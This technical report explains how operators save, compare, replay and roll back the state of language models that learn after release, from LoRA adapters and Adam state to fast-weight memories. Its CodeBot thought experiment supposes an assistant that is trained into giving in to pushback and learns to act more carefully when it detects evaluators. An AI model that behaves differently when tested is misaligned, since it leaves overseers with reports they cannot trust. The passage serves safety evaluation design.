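# Saving, comparing and rolling back the learned state of AI models that change in use

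## What changes when a deployed model learns, and why keep earlier copies?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training: an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time until the program predicts its training text well. Most developers then stop adjusting the weights and release the model. Others retrain the weights on what people do with the product, fit a small set of extra weights for each customer, or build in a memory that changes with every word of input. Such a model may behave differently in its sixth month than in its first. Its operator therefore needs ways to save earlier versions, compare them with the current one, and go back if a change was bad.

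### Weights, activations and context

Much of a language model's computation is multiplication. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers x, say 4,096 of them, by a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which gives another list. These lists are called activations. The program computes them for each text and can discard them once the reply is complete, but it keeps the weights. The text the model processes, called the context, consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached, all split into word fragments called tokens.

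When someone corrects a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed after release), the correction becomes part of the context and affects later activations, but not the weights. Goedecke's *What's so hard about continuous learning?* likens the context to short-term working memory. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

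ChatGPT keeps details about its users, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences, Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. But a model that recalls a user's name is looking it up in its context, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes from learning. An operator can delete a harmful document, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the weights themselves, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

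Freezing also makes testing simpler. Evaluators test the same set of numbers that users later receive, so the results hold until the developer ships a new set.

The leading laboratories still sold their models on roughly these terms in late 2026. Anthropic was the most explicit. Software requests a model by an identifier, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, whose examples include Claude Fable 5.2, commits the company to leaving the weights and configuration behind an existing identifier unchanged and giving any updated version a new identifier. Willison (2024) had already quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic saying that the company's servers load the model each time "from a frozen pristine copy". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation offers customers fixed versions so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, and it lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) as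 unsupported for that model. Google commits to less, saying that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and any name ending in "latest" switches to a new model at each release.

Only Anthropic's wording rules out learning between releases. OpenAI and Google do not mention learning from users in these documents, though OpenAI's promise of consistent behaviour would be hard to keep if the weights changed with every conversation. A company could still collect feedback and train the next version on it.

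A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that it sometimes changes the software around a model, such as the safety classifiers or the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and that customers may notice.

It is unclear whether frozen weights will remain the norm. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning after release. One of them, Engram, came out of stealth in June 2026 with $98 million, according to Quartz (2026). In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders describe a future in which everyone has a model that is always training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that any of this is necessary. He argues that if models keep getting better at using a long context, they can learn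 on the job without changes to their weights.

### Three forms of adapted state

The base model is the set of weights as released. Adapted state is everything that learning in use has changed since release. It takes three main forms, which differ considerably in how easily an operator can find and remove the change.

The most direct way for a deployed model to learn is retraining on live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on real users' sessions and produces a new version about every five hours. Such training can change any entry in any table, which means up to 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 table. The retrained table doesn't show how much of each number came from the base model and how much from later use. An entry that is now 0.497 may have started at 0.5 or at 0.2. The plainest reason to keep a copy of the base model is that only the copy shows where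 each entry started.

An adapter keeps the change separate from the start. The operator freezes the base weights and trains a small set of extra weights beside them. In the usual design, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the layer works with

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the frozen table and B and A are two thin ones. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A squeezes the incoming list down to 16 numbers, B expands those back to 4,096, and the layer adds the outcome to what W₀ produces. Each thin table holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable weights for this layer against 16.8 million in the full table, or one for every 128. At two bytes a number that is about a quarter of a megabyte in place of 34.

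Although the product BA has as many entries as W₀, the saving restricts it to changes that pass through the 16-number bottleneck. The change sits in its own file, so the operator can leave that file out and the layer will compute with W₀ again, unless someone has merged the adapter by adding BA to W₀ and storing only the sum.

A third thing that can change is a fast-weight memory, a table or small network inside the model that is updated with every stretch of input. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, distinguish it from the surrounding "slow" weights, which stay fixed during use and determine how each new token changes the memory. In their example, a model follows a long story in which someone puts a key in a pantry and later moves it to a bedroom. Thousands of tokens later, the memory must yield "bedroom", so it has to both remember the key and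 replace its old location with the new one.

The memory normally belongs to one stream of text, and a new stream starts with a fresh memory. So a model can still hold something it learned from the text it is processing, even when all its slow weights are frozen and every check shows that its files are unchanged.

### The same update, discarded or saved

Test-time training applies this idea to ordinary weights. The program updates some of them while handling a request, uses the updated values for that request, and then usually puts the old ones back. One can write it as an update operator U followed by a reset:

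W₁ = U(W₀, x), then the reply from W₁, then W ← W₀

In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, for example, Saka (2026) took off-the-shelf models and made one group of weights in the last quarter of their layers writable. Each model processed a book in chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, the program first recorded the loss, which is high when the model predicts the text badly, then adjusted the writable weights by one small step in the direction that would have lowered it. The program restored the original weights before the next book.

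In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the loss fell for all 98 books, by 7% on average, though the writable weights changed by only about 0.2% of their overall size. Processing took roughly a third to a half longer. The gain was in style and vocabulary. When Saka tested whether the updated weights helped a model answer questions about parts of a document it could no longer access, they recovered none of the lost accuracy. Models that already had a built-in fast-weight memory gained less than 1%, apparently because that memory already served the same purpose.

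For example, a single weight in such a model might start at 0.5000. If the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to this weight, is 0.3 and the step size is 0.01, the update subtracts 0.003 and leaves 0.4970. The model writes its reply with that value. If the program then restores 0.5000, the change was transient. It ended at a known point, and nobody had to remember to remove it. If the program instead saves 0.4970 to disk and loads it for the next request, the change is persistent and stays until someone removes it. The two cases use the same arithmetic and differ in a line or two of code that runs after the reply, so an outsider could not tell them apart by examining the update itself.

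This also applies to changes outside the weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of modifying a trained model and treats "persistence", or how long the change lasts, as a separate axis from the mechanism. For example, text that a company inserts into the context may last for one request or stay in the product's configuration for a year.

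Saving an update also makes a bad one more harmful. Saka tried two ways of writing something specific into a model. The first repeated the gradient step on the sentence to be stored. The model could then recall the stored facts in a chat 30% of the time, against 80% when they were in the context, and it lost 36 to 38 points on GSM8K, an unrelated test of school mathematics. The second trained the weights, in one version a rank-16 LoRA, to reproduce the judgments the model made with the statement in its context. That worked almost as well as leaving the statement in the context, and the mathematics score held, even though both methods had changed the same weights by a similar amount. A reset would have removed the damage from the first method along with the update, whereas a saved copy would have carried it into every later conversation.

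### Why an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how learning after release affects safety testing. CodeBot passes its evaluation before release because it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

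Six months later the report may be wrong in several ways, even if nobody has attacked the model. CodeBot has become better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers have discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. Users have often pushed back when it refused a request, and since most of them had honest purposes, training that rewards user satisfaction has taught it to give in. The safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so nothing prevents later training from overwriting it. CodeBot may also have learned to recognize formal tests, in which case it is more careful with evaluators than with customers.

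The usual procedure is to receive a model M, test it, write a report about it and release it. The report is useful because people use the same M that evaluators tested. If the model learns after release, people use M′, then M″, and so on, while the report still describes M. As the Initiative puts it, the evaluators "evaluated a product, but users consume a process". Continuous testing only partly solves this, because a model that learns from its interactions can also learn from the tests.

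CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the Initiative does not measure how quickly a real evaluation goes out of date. It also judged in January 2026 that this kind of learning was still some way off for the most capable models. Whatever the rate of change, a report on M describes only M, and an operator has to find out case by case how far M″ has moved from it in any respect that matters. Cursor's model falls somewhere between CodeBot and a frozen model, since it changes several times a day but in separate versions, each of which someone could in principle save and test.

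Tests can miss some of a model's behaviour even when the model is frozen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything and that operators need to be able to pause or roll back. When a model learns in use, the tests miss some behaviour from the start and describe less of it as the model changes.

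### Saving, comparing, restoring and keeping apart

Suppose CodeBot's operator notices in month six that the assistant has begun to help with malware. If the operator has kept only the current weights, it can do little except retrain the model, which may not fix the problem. If it has saved a snapshot (a copy of the adapted state) each week, it can run the original malware tests on the old copies and find the week in which the refusals weakened. A diff, which compares the weights, activations or behaviour of two versions, may then show what changed that week. Rollback puts an earlier snapshot or the base model back into service, but it also discards anything useful CodeBot has learned since then, such as a new library or a customer's coding conventions.

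The operator has to isolate each customer's learning beforehand. If each customer's learning goes into a separate adapter, a customer who persistently pushes against the model's refusals should weaken them only in that customer's copy, and the operator has one small file to replace.

Businesses appear to want auditability and rollback before they will let a model alter itself. Gradient Flow lists both among the needs that hold back routine weight updates, along with privacy, protection against poisoned data and tests for lost abilities. Changes to stored notes and written instructions are spreading faster than weight updates, partly because people can inspect and reverse them easily.

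Developers also keep old models for other reasons. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* mentions users who value a particular model, researchers who need it, and possible risks to the welfare of the models themselves. Saving the weights of a frozen model preserves everything that training produced. A model that is still learning has more to save, because the algorithm that updates it often keeps running averages of its past steps, which affect the next step.

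## What must be saved to restore an earlier state exactly?

An operator needs little more than a model's weights to put an old version back into service. For that version to continue learning as it did the first time, the operator also needs several other things that are not recorded in the weights but help determine the next update.

### The parts of a full snapshot

A complete snapshot of a learning model contains:

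- the weights, at the precision the training program uses
- the optimizer's running averages, usually two numbers for every weight
- the state of the random-number generators
- the position in the training data and the order of the examples still to come
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each step, and the point the run has reached in it
- the software environment, meaning library versions, type of chip, number format and settings

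The running averages are easy to overlook. Adam, the most common optimizer, updates a weight w from its gradient g in three lines (leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run):

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − η m / √v

Here m is an average of recent gradients, v is an average of their squares, and η is the learning rate. Suppose two copies of a model both have the weight w = 0.5, with v = 0.04 and η = 0.001, but m is 0.2 in one copy and −0.2 in the other. Both then train on an example that gives a gradient of −0.1. In the first copy, m becomes 0.17 and the weight falls to 0.49915. In the second, m becomes −0.19 and the weight rises to 0.50095. Restoring only the weight and resetting both averages to zero before training on that example would give 0.501. The copies had the same weights before the example, so no test of their answers could have revealed the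 difference in m.

RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which a run that keeps Adam's averages on disk will not resume if those files are missing. Otherwise, Adam would restart from zero without warning.

Saving a random seed is not always enough either. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.6 billion weights so that outsiders can check every step. They note that one seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU. Their software therefore computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the data can change too, since conventional software shuffles examples differently when the number of GPUs changes. Their snapshots record how many documents the run has taken from each source, the exact state of the generator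 that picks the next source, and any text left over in the buffer.

When a model learns from its users, its training data arrives only once, so an operator who wants to repeat the training must have kept the conversations, which creates privacy problems.

### Storage for a model with 8 billion weights

Servers usually hold weights in BF16, a two-byte format with two to three significant digits, so 8 billion weights take 16 GB. The training program also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of each weight and Adam's two averages, at four bytes each. These add up to 12 bytes per weight, or 96 GB. Including the served copy in the snapshot brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, or 112 GB. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a full checkpoint of 106.6 GB for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7.6 billion weights, which is also about 14 bytes per weight.

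At Cursor's rate of one new version every five hours, an operator with a model of this size would have 1,752 versions after a year. The served weights alone would take up 28 TB, and full snapshots would take up 196 TB.

Successive saved copies of a model can be mostly identical. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of a model's BF16 weights changed between one update and the next during reinforcement learning, because most updates were too small to change the rounded value. For example, if a weight of 0.5 rises by 0.0001 at each step, the BF16 copy is still 0.5 after 19 steps and jumps to 0.5039 at the twentieth. An operator can therefore save just the positions and new values of the weights that changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that this made files about 79 times smaller. These files reproduce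 the served weights bit for bit, but they cannot reproduce the training program's four-byte weights, which also include the small changes that rounding removes from the BF16 copy.

An adapter is smaller still. At rank 16, on all the attention and feed-forward tables of Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 42 million weights.

| What the operator saves | Size | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Served weights | 16 GB | The version as users met it |
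| Served weights plus full Adam state | 112 GB | The version and, with the data position and settings, its further learning |
| Served weights that one update changed | About 0.2 GB | The served version exactly, given the one before it |
| One-bit delta | About 3 GB | An approximation of the served version, given the base model |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB, or 0.6 GB with Adam state | The adapter exactly, given the base model |

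### Saving only the layers that have moved

LayerCheck reduces the cost of full snapshots by saving different layers at different times. After every step it calculates how far each layer has moved relative to its size:

u = mean |W(t) − W(t−1)| / mean |W(t−1)|

It adds these values up, and when a layer's total reaches about 0.001 (0.1%), it saves that layer with its Adam averages and resets the total to zero. Because the formula uses absolute values, a layer that moves back and forth also reaches the threshold. Most layers were due for saving about every 200 steps. A separate rule saves any layer whose last copy is 1,000 steps old.

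In one run of 1,692 steps on Qwen2.5-7B, LayerCheck wrote 1.2 TB, compared with 19 TB for LowDiff, an earlier method that stores only differences. Saving everything at every step wrote 180 TB, but that comparison is less fair because few operators would save that often.

After a crash, LayerCheck assembles a model from the latest copy of each layer, so one layer may come from step 250 and its neighbour from step 290. The model almost certainly never had this combination of weights during training, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether this matters, they crashed a run at steps 299, 799 and 1,299 and resumed from the composite each time. The final loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by at most 0.54%. They also give a mathematical bound on the harm, but it assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which language models don't have.

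That is good evidence for crash recovery, where the aim is to finish training with a model of the same quality, but weaker evidence for rollback. An operator rolls back to a version because somebody tested it, and nobody has tested the composite. Loss is also an average over a lot of text, so it could hide a change in something narrow, such as refusals of dangerous requests. It would be sensible to save layers separately between releases and take a full snapshot of every version that goes to evaluators.

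Some companies have deliberately served models that mix weights from different times. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani et al., 2024) describes a system at Meta that sends only the most important changes in a recommendation model to the running servers, which then hold both fresh and stale weights. Occasional full updates limit the gap between the served model and the fresh one. Accuracy stayed comparable to that of a fully fresh model, while the system sent less than a thirteenth of the data. In such a system, the exact model a user encountered may never have existed on the training side.

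### What a one-bit delta loses

A delta is the difference between the adapted weights and the base weights. *BitDelta* (2024) compresses it by keeping only the sign of each difference and one scale for the whole table:

W ≈ W_base + α · sign(W_adapted − W_base)

If three weights have changed by +0.003, −0.001 and +0.0002, their average size of change is 0.0014, so the compressed version changes them by +0.0014, −0.0014 and +0.0014. This keeps the direction of each change but loses its individual size. Even a weight that never changed is shifted up or down, because a single bit can't represent zero. The scale, 0.0014 in this example, matters a good deal, and *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) warns that using signs alone can severely damage performance. BitDelta therefore tunes its scales after compression so that the compressed model's outputs resemble the original's.

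Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, use a separate scale for each row or column. They stored the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version in 2.98 GB, about a fifth of the full size, and loaded it in 0.8 seconds instead of 2.08. The sign bits take up about 0.87 GB of this. The rest matches the size of the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which the method leaves uncompressed.

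On five multiple-choice tests, the compressed model averaged 70.2% and the original 69.3%. Although the compressed model scored higher, the difference confirms that it is a different model. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov say they want to preserve what the network computes rather than its exact weights, and they tuned the scales on 200 samples of ordinary web text. Their tests covered science questions and common sense but not refusals or other safety behaviour. A one-bit delta is a compact way to keep many versions available for comparison, but it cannot replace the snapshot of a version that passed an evaluation, and it contains no optimizer state from which to continue training.

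### Rebuilding a state by replay

An operator can also save fewer snapshots and keep a log of what happened between them. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to restore an earlier state exactly from a snapshot and a log, and how to leave out chosen examples while doing so.

The program trains on microbatches, small groups of examples whose gradients it adds up before changing the weights. For each microbatch it writes a 32-byte record: eight bytes to check the examples' identifiers, eight for the random seed, four for the learning rate, four for the number of the update, two for the size of the group, two for flags that mark where an update ends, and four for a checksum that detects damage. A separate file lists the identifiers in order. For Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, the records and the list took up 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint.

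The program restores a past state by loading the last snapshot before it and repeating the logged steps. To omit some examples, it finds the first update that used any of them, loads a snapshot from before that update, and builds a new copy of the data without them. When the replay reaches an omitted example, it substitutes a dummy text whose loss has a weight of zero. The dummy adds nothing to the gradient but keeps the group the same size, so the arithmetic on the remaining examples doesn't change. The loss has to be a sum, because omitting an example from an average would change the divisor and rescale all the others. If every example in an update has been omitted, the program skips that update, because Adam would otherwise change its averages, and possibly the weights, even with a gradient of zero.

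X first replayed the training of Pythia 2.8B with nothing omitted and recovered the original result exactly. He then omitted 1,013 of the 20,256 examples and compared the replay with a separate run that gave those examples zero weight. The two runs matched exactly in all 2,775,208,960 elements of the model and in the optimizer state.

The match shows that the replay omitted data as the method defines omission, but not that the model equals one trained from scratch on the remaining data. In a smaller model, packing the remaining examples into new groups produced different weights every time. The two runs also shared most of their code, so a bug in the common part would have affected both.

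Replay has practical limits too. The operator must keep the log from the start, since nobody can reconstruct it for a model that is already trained. Omission can also be expensive. If the omitted examples number m and lie at random points in a run, the earliest of them comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, and the operator must repeat the rest:

share to repeat ≈ m / (m + 1)

Removing one example means replaying half the run on average, removing 20 means replaying 95%, and removing 1,013 means replaying 99.9%. In the Pythia experiment, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training took 3,183. Leaving out a customer whose conversations are scattered over a year would therefore mean repeating almost a year's training, which is one reason to look for ways to subtract an update instead.

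All of these runs used a single GPU. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Dividing a sum differently among many GPUs changes the order of addition, and after thousands of updates the weights differ.

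Researchers overcame this limit during 2026. Donaghy and colleagues fix the order of every sum, which lets anyone repeat a single step of their cluster's run on one ordinary machine. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times the normal running time. Their own method relies on the fact that an exact sum is the same in any order. It checks whether the usual fast sum was exact and recomputes it only where it was not. Over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-weight model in a four-bit format, the method produced identical weights and optimizer state on AMD and NVIDIA chips. At larger input sizes, it added 12% to 61% to the time per step.

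*ReplayAudit* (2026) applied replay to fine-tuning by an outside contractor and exactly reproduced all 2,100 test steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. It also shows that the log must include the base model's identity. Without it, a contractor could swap in a different base model and still pass the audit.

### Why restored weights can still answer differently

An operator who restores last month's weights perfectly may still get a different reply to a saved prompt. Part of the reason may be deliberate randomness in picking each token, but replies can differ even when the program always picks the most probable token.

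Identical requests get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies, according to an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab quoted in Willison (2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the results. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that small change is enough to alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

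Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that fix the order of the sums in a model's linear layers, and these gave bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips. They also found that one model's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight appeared to show differences between GPUs.

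Thinking Machines Lab published routines whose results don't depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gave the same output 1,000 times in a row with these routines. According to Rhyner and colleagues, processing took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those modes by comparing the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's normal mode matched in 177 of 296 comparisons across different batches, and its deterministic mode matched in all 296. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic mode they tried failed at least one comparison in each kind of test. vLLM's matched in none of the 90 comparisons where the server split a long prompt into different pieces. Their own serving program, which they formally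 proved deterministic, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It ran faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than the normal modes.

Other designs avoid special routines for most of the computation. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, checks them against a fixed procedure and rolls back if they differ, so only requests that require determinism need these extra steps. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape.

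Comparing the restored model's replies with its earlier ones therefore cannot prove that a rollback succeeded or failed, so the operator has to check the weights directly.

### Checking which weights the servers hold

An operator can check that a snapshot has not changed by recording its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and comparing it later. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. But a correct file on disk does not guarantee that every server has loaded it.

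RadixArk's system can send new weights to its servers as numbered versions. It writes the index last, so that no server reads a half-finished version, and it computes a checksum for each table of the resulting weights before loading them. The default format stores the bitwise difference between two versions, and applying that difference twice restores the old weights. Without the checksum, a server that retried an update would silently return to the previous version.

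A separate test checks for tables that the transfer missed. The system fills the server's memory with random numbers before sending the weights, so any table that did not arrive still contains those numbers. Before an evaluation on dedicated servers, the system also confirms that every server reports the expected version, because a single outdated server would mix results from two models into one score.

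Customers can check much less. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares a service's replies with those from a reference copy of the weights. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77%. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, so they can only compare the service's replies with its past ones. *DiFR* (2025) proposes spot checks that allow for rounding noise, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for requests that look like checks.

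Hashes don't stop an operator from replacing both the file and its recorded hash, but secure hardware can help. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server whose code anyone can inspect. The server computes the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the chip includes that hash in a signed statement, so outsiders can verify the version without seeing the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does the same for a base model and its adapter together, but takes the hash once, at start-up, and reuses it for every later reply. This works for a frozen model, but if the weights change while the server is running, the operator has to take a new hash after every update.

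## How is a memory that changes with every token saved and rewound?

Some widely used models combine ordinary attention layers with layers that have a fast-weight memory. This memory changes with every token, which is far too often for anyone to hash every version. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among these hybrid models. A server may have to save and rewind the memory many times while generating a single reply.

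### A table that learns from each token

Gated DeltaNet, the design in the Qwen models, keeps its memory in tables of 128 by 128 numbers. For each token, the layer's fixed weights produce a key k (the label under which to store something), a value v (what to store) and a query q (the label to look up), each a list of 128 numbers. They also produce a decay a and a write strength b, both between 0 and 1. The layer then updates its table S and reads an output o from it:

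Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − bₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + bₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

Multiplying the table by a key returns the value stored under that key. The factor a shrinks everything in the old table a little, so old values fade. Inside the bracket, the identity matrix I leaves the table unchanged, while −b k kᵀ erases a fraction b of the value stored under the current key. The last term adds the new value, scaled by b, under the same key.

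Suppose the table holds "Monday" under the key for a meeting's day, and later in the text the meeting moves to Friday. With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and a key of length 1, the decay leaves 90% of "Monday", the erasure removes 80% of what remains, and the last term adds 80% of "Friday". For that key, the table now returns 0.18 × Monday + 0.8 × Friday. A value under a completely unrelated key only decays to 90%.

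Collecting the terms that contain kᵀ gives a shorter form of the same update:

Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ kₜᵀ, where uₜ = bₜ (vₜ − aₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ)

The bracket is now a prediction error, the new value minus what the table returns for that key after decay. Kim and Kothari note that, without the decay, the update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with b as the step size. That is why the table counts as a fast-weight memory. It works like any other layer of weights, except that the model trains it on each token as it reads.

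### Why the update cannot run backwards

An attention layer caches a separate key and value for each token. To rewind by ten tokens, the program drops the last ten entries, usually by moving a pointer. In the meeting example, the cache would have one entry for Monday and another for Friday, whereas the table blends the two in the same cells.

A program that had logged a, b, k and v could try to undo a token with algebra. It would subtract b v kᵀ, reverse the erasure and divide by a. But the division also enlarges any rounding error in the table. With a decay of 0.9, each step back multiplies the error by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and 100 steps multiply it by

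(1/0.9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37,600

Four-byte numbers are accurate to about seven digits, so only two or three digits would remain correct. With two-byte numbers, the error would be much larger than the contents of the table. Reversing the erasure increases the error further, because the program must also divide whatever lies along the key by 1 − b, which is 0.2 in the example. As b approaches 1, the old value disappears and cannot be recovered.

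An error in an old copy shrinks with every token as the update runs forwards, whereas running the update backwards makes errors grow. It is therefore much safer to restart from an earlier copy and repeat the updates than to step back from the current table.

### Rejected drafts and shared beginnings

Servers often need to rewind because of speculative decoding, which speeds up replies. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the draft tokens before the first one that fails, under an acceptance rule that gives the reply the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. But the check updates the memory with every draft token, including the rejected ones. If the server accepts two draft tokens out of three, it needs the memory as it was after the second.

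If a server kept the final table, rejected drafts would "pollute durable model state", in the words of *SpecLA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For example, the small model might draft "Sunday" as the day of the meeting and the large model might reject it. The reply would correctly read "Friday", but the table would still contain a trace of "Sunday", and the transcript wouldn't show why. Later tokens would shrink that trace, but if it had already led to a wrong word in the reply, that word would stay.

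The other common reason is prefix caching. Many requests begin with the same instructions, so a server can save its state after processing them and resume from there. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prompts that share their first 350 tokens. The server can cut the attention cache back to 350 entries. The tables can't be cut back the same way because later tokens have already changed them, so the server needs a snapshot from token 350 or earlier. If the latest usable snapshot is from token 300, the server must process 50 tokens again.

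These snapshots take up a lot of memory, even for a fairly small model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the state of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers occupies 50.25 MiB per sequence, regardless of the sequence's length. The cache for the eight attention layers grows by 32 KiB per token, so one snapshot takes up as much space as the attention cache for about 1,600 tokens. The tables account for 48 MiB of the snapshot. The remaining 2.25 MiB matches the size of the last three inputs to a short filter that each DeltaNet layer applies before its update. The server must restore those inputs too.

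### Snapshots, token replay and saved updates

The simplest way to handle rejected draft tokens is to save a snapshot of the state after each draft token and restore the right one afterwards, bit for bit. Ghantasala (2026) reports in *TreeWY* that this is the default in both vLLM and SGLang. With three draft tokens, the server holds four copies of the state, which take up 120 MiB per sequence for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights and 360 MiB for one with 397 billion. A server that handles hundreds of sequences at once soon runs out of memory, and it also spends time writing the copies. When Liou and colleagues ran 512 requests together on a 122-billion-weight model, vLLM was slower with speculative decoding than without it.

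Alternatively, the server can keep one snapshot from before the drafts and run the model again on the accepted tokens. This takes almost no extra memory but repeats work that the check has already done. Most of that work goes into computing k, v, a and b from the token. Applying them to the table is cheap, so Wang and colleagues save these numbers during the check. They compared the options on a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion weights:

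| What the server keeps for eight drafts | Size per layer | How it recovers the state |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot after each draft | 16 MiB | Picks the right snapshot |
| The tokens | A few bytes per token | Runs the model again, 29.73 ms for four accepted tokens |
| The numbers behind each update | 128.5 KiB | Applies the accepted updates, 8.62 ms for four accepted tokens |

Their system also delays the recovery until the next check, when it has to load the table anyway. Overall, it generated text up to 1.70 times as fast as ordinary decoding on school mathematics problems, but only 1.06 times as fast on a programming test.

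### How ReplaySSM works

ReplaySSM goes further and stops writing out the current table after every token. It represents the memory as one snapshot, the checkpoint, plus a buffer with records of the most recent updates. For Gated DeltaNet, each record contains a, u and k. After h tokens, the current table is

S = (a₁ a₂ ⋯ aₕ) S_checkpoint + the sum over j of (aⱼ₊₁ ⋯ aₕ) uⱼ kⱼᵀ

Each update is multiplied by the decays that came after it. For example, if the memory is a single number with a checkpoint of 10, a decay of 0.9 and two later updates of 1 and 2, its current value is 0.81 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 + 2 = 11. To undo the last token, the program leaves out the last record and computes 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so it never has to divide by the decay.

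In ordinary decoding, the program does the following for each token:

1. It loads the checkpoint and the buffer and rebuilds the previous table in the chip's fast local memory.
2. It computes u for the new token, adds the record to the buffer, updates the local table and reads the output from it.
3. If the buffer now holds 16 records, it saves the table as the new checkpoint and empties the buffer. Otherwise it discards the local table.

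Over 16 tokens, both methods read the full table 16 times, but the usual method also writes it 16 times, while ReplaySSM writes it once. Liou and colleagues calculated that this cut one Nemotron-3 model's memory traffic to about 58% of the usual method's, including the traffic for the records.

With speculative decoding, the program puts the draft tokens' records in the buffer after the accepted ones and computes all the outputs from the checkpoint and the buffer. Suppose the buffer holds ten accepted records and the server checks four more tokens, whose records go into positions 11 to 14. If the server accepts two of them, the program moves its counter from 10 to 12, and the next drafts overwrite positions 13 and 14. If the buffer already held 13 accepted records, four more would exceed the limit of 16, so the program would first fold the 13 into the checkpoint. It can do this before the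 server checks the new drafts, because it folds only accepted records into the checkpoint.

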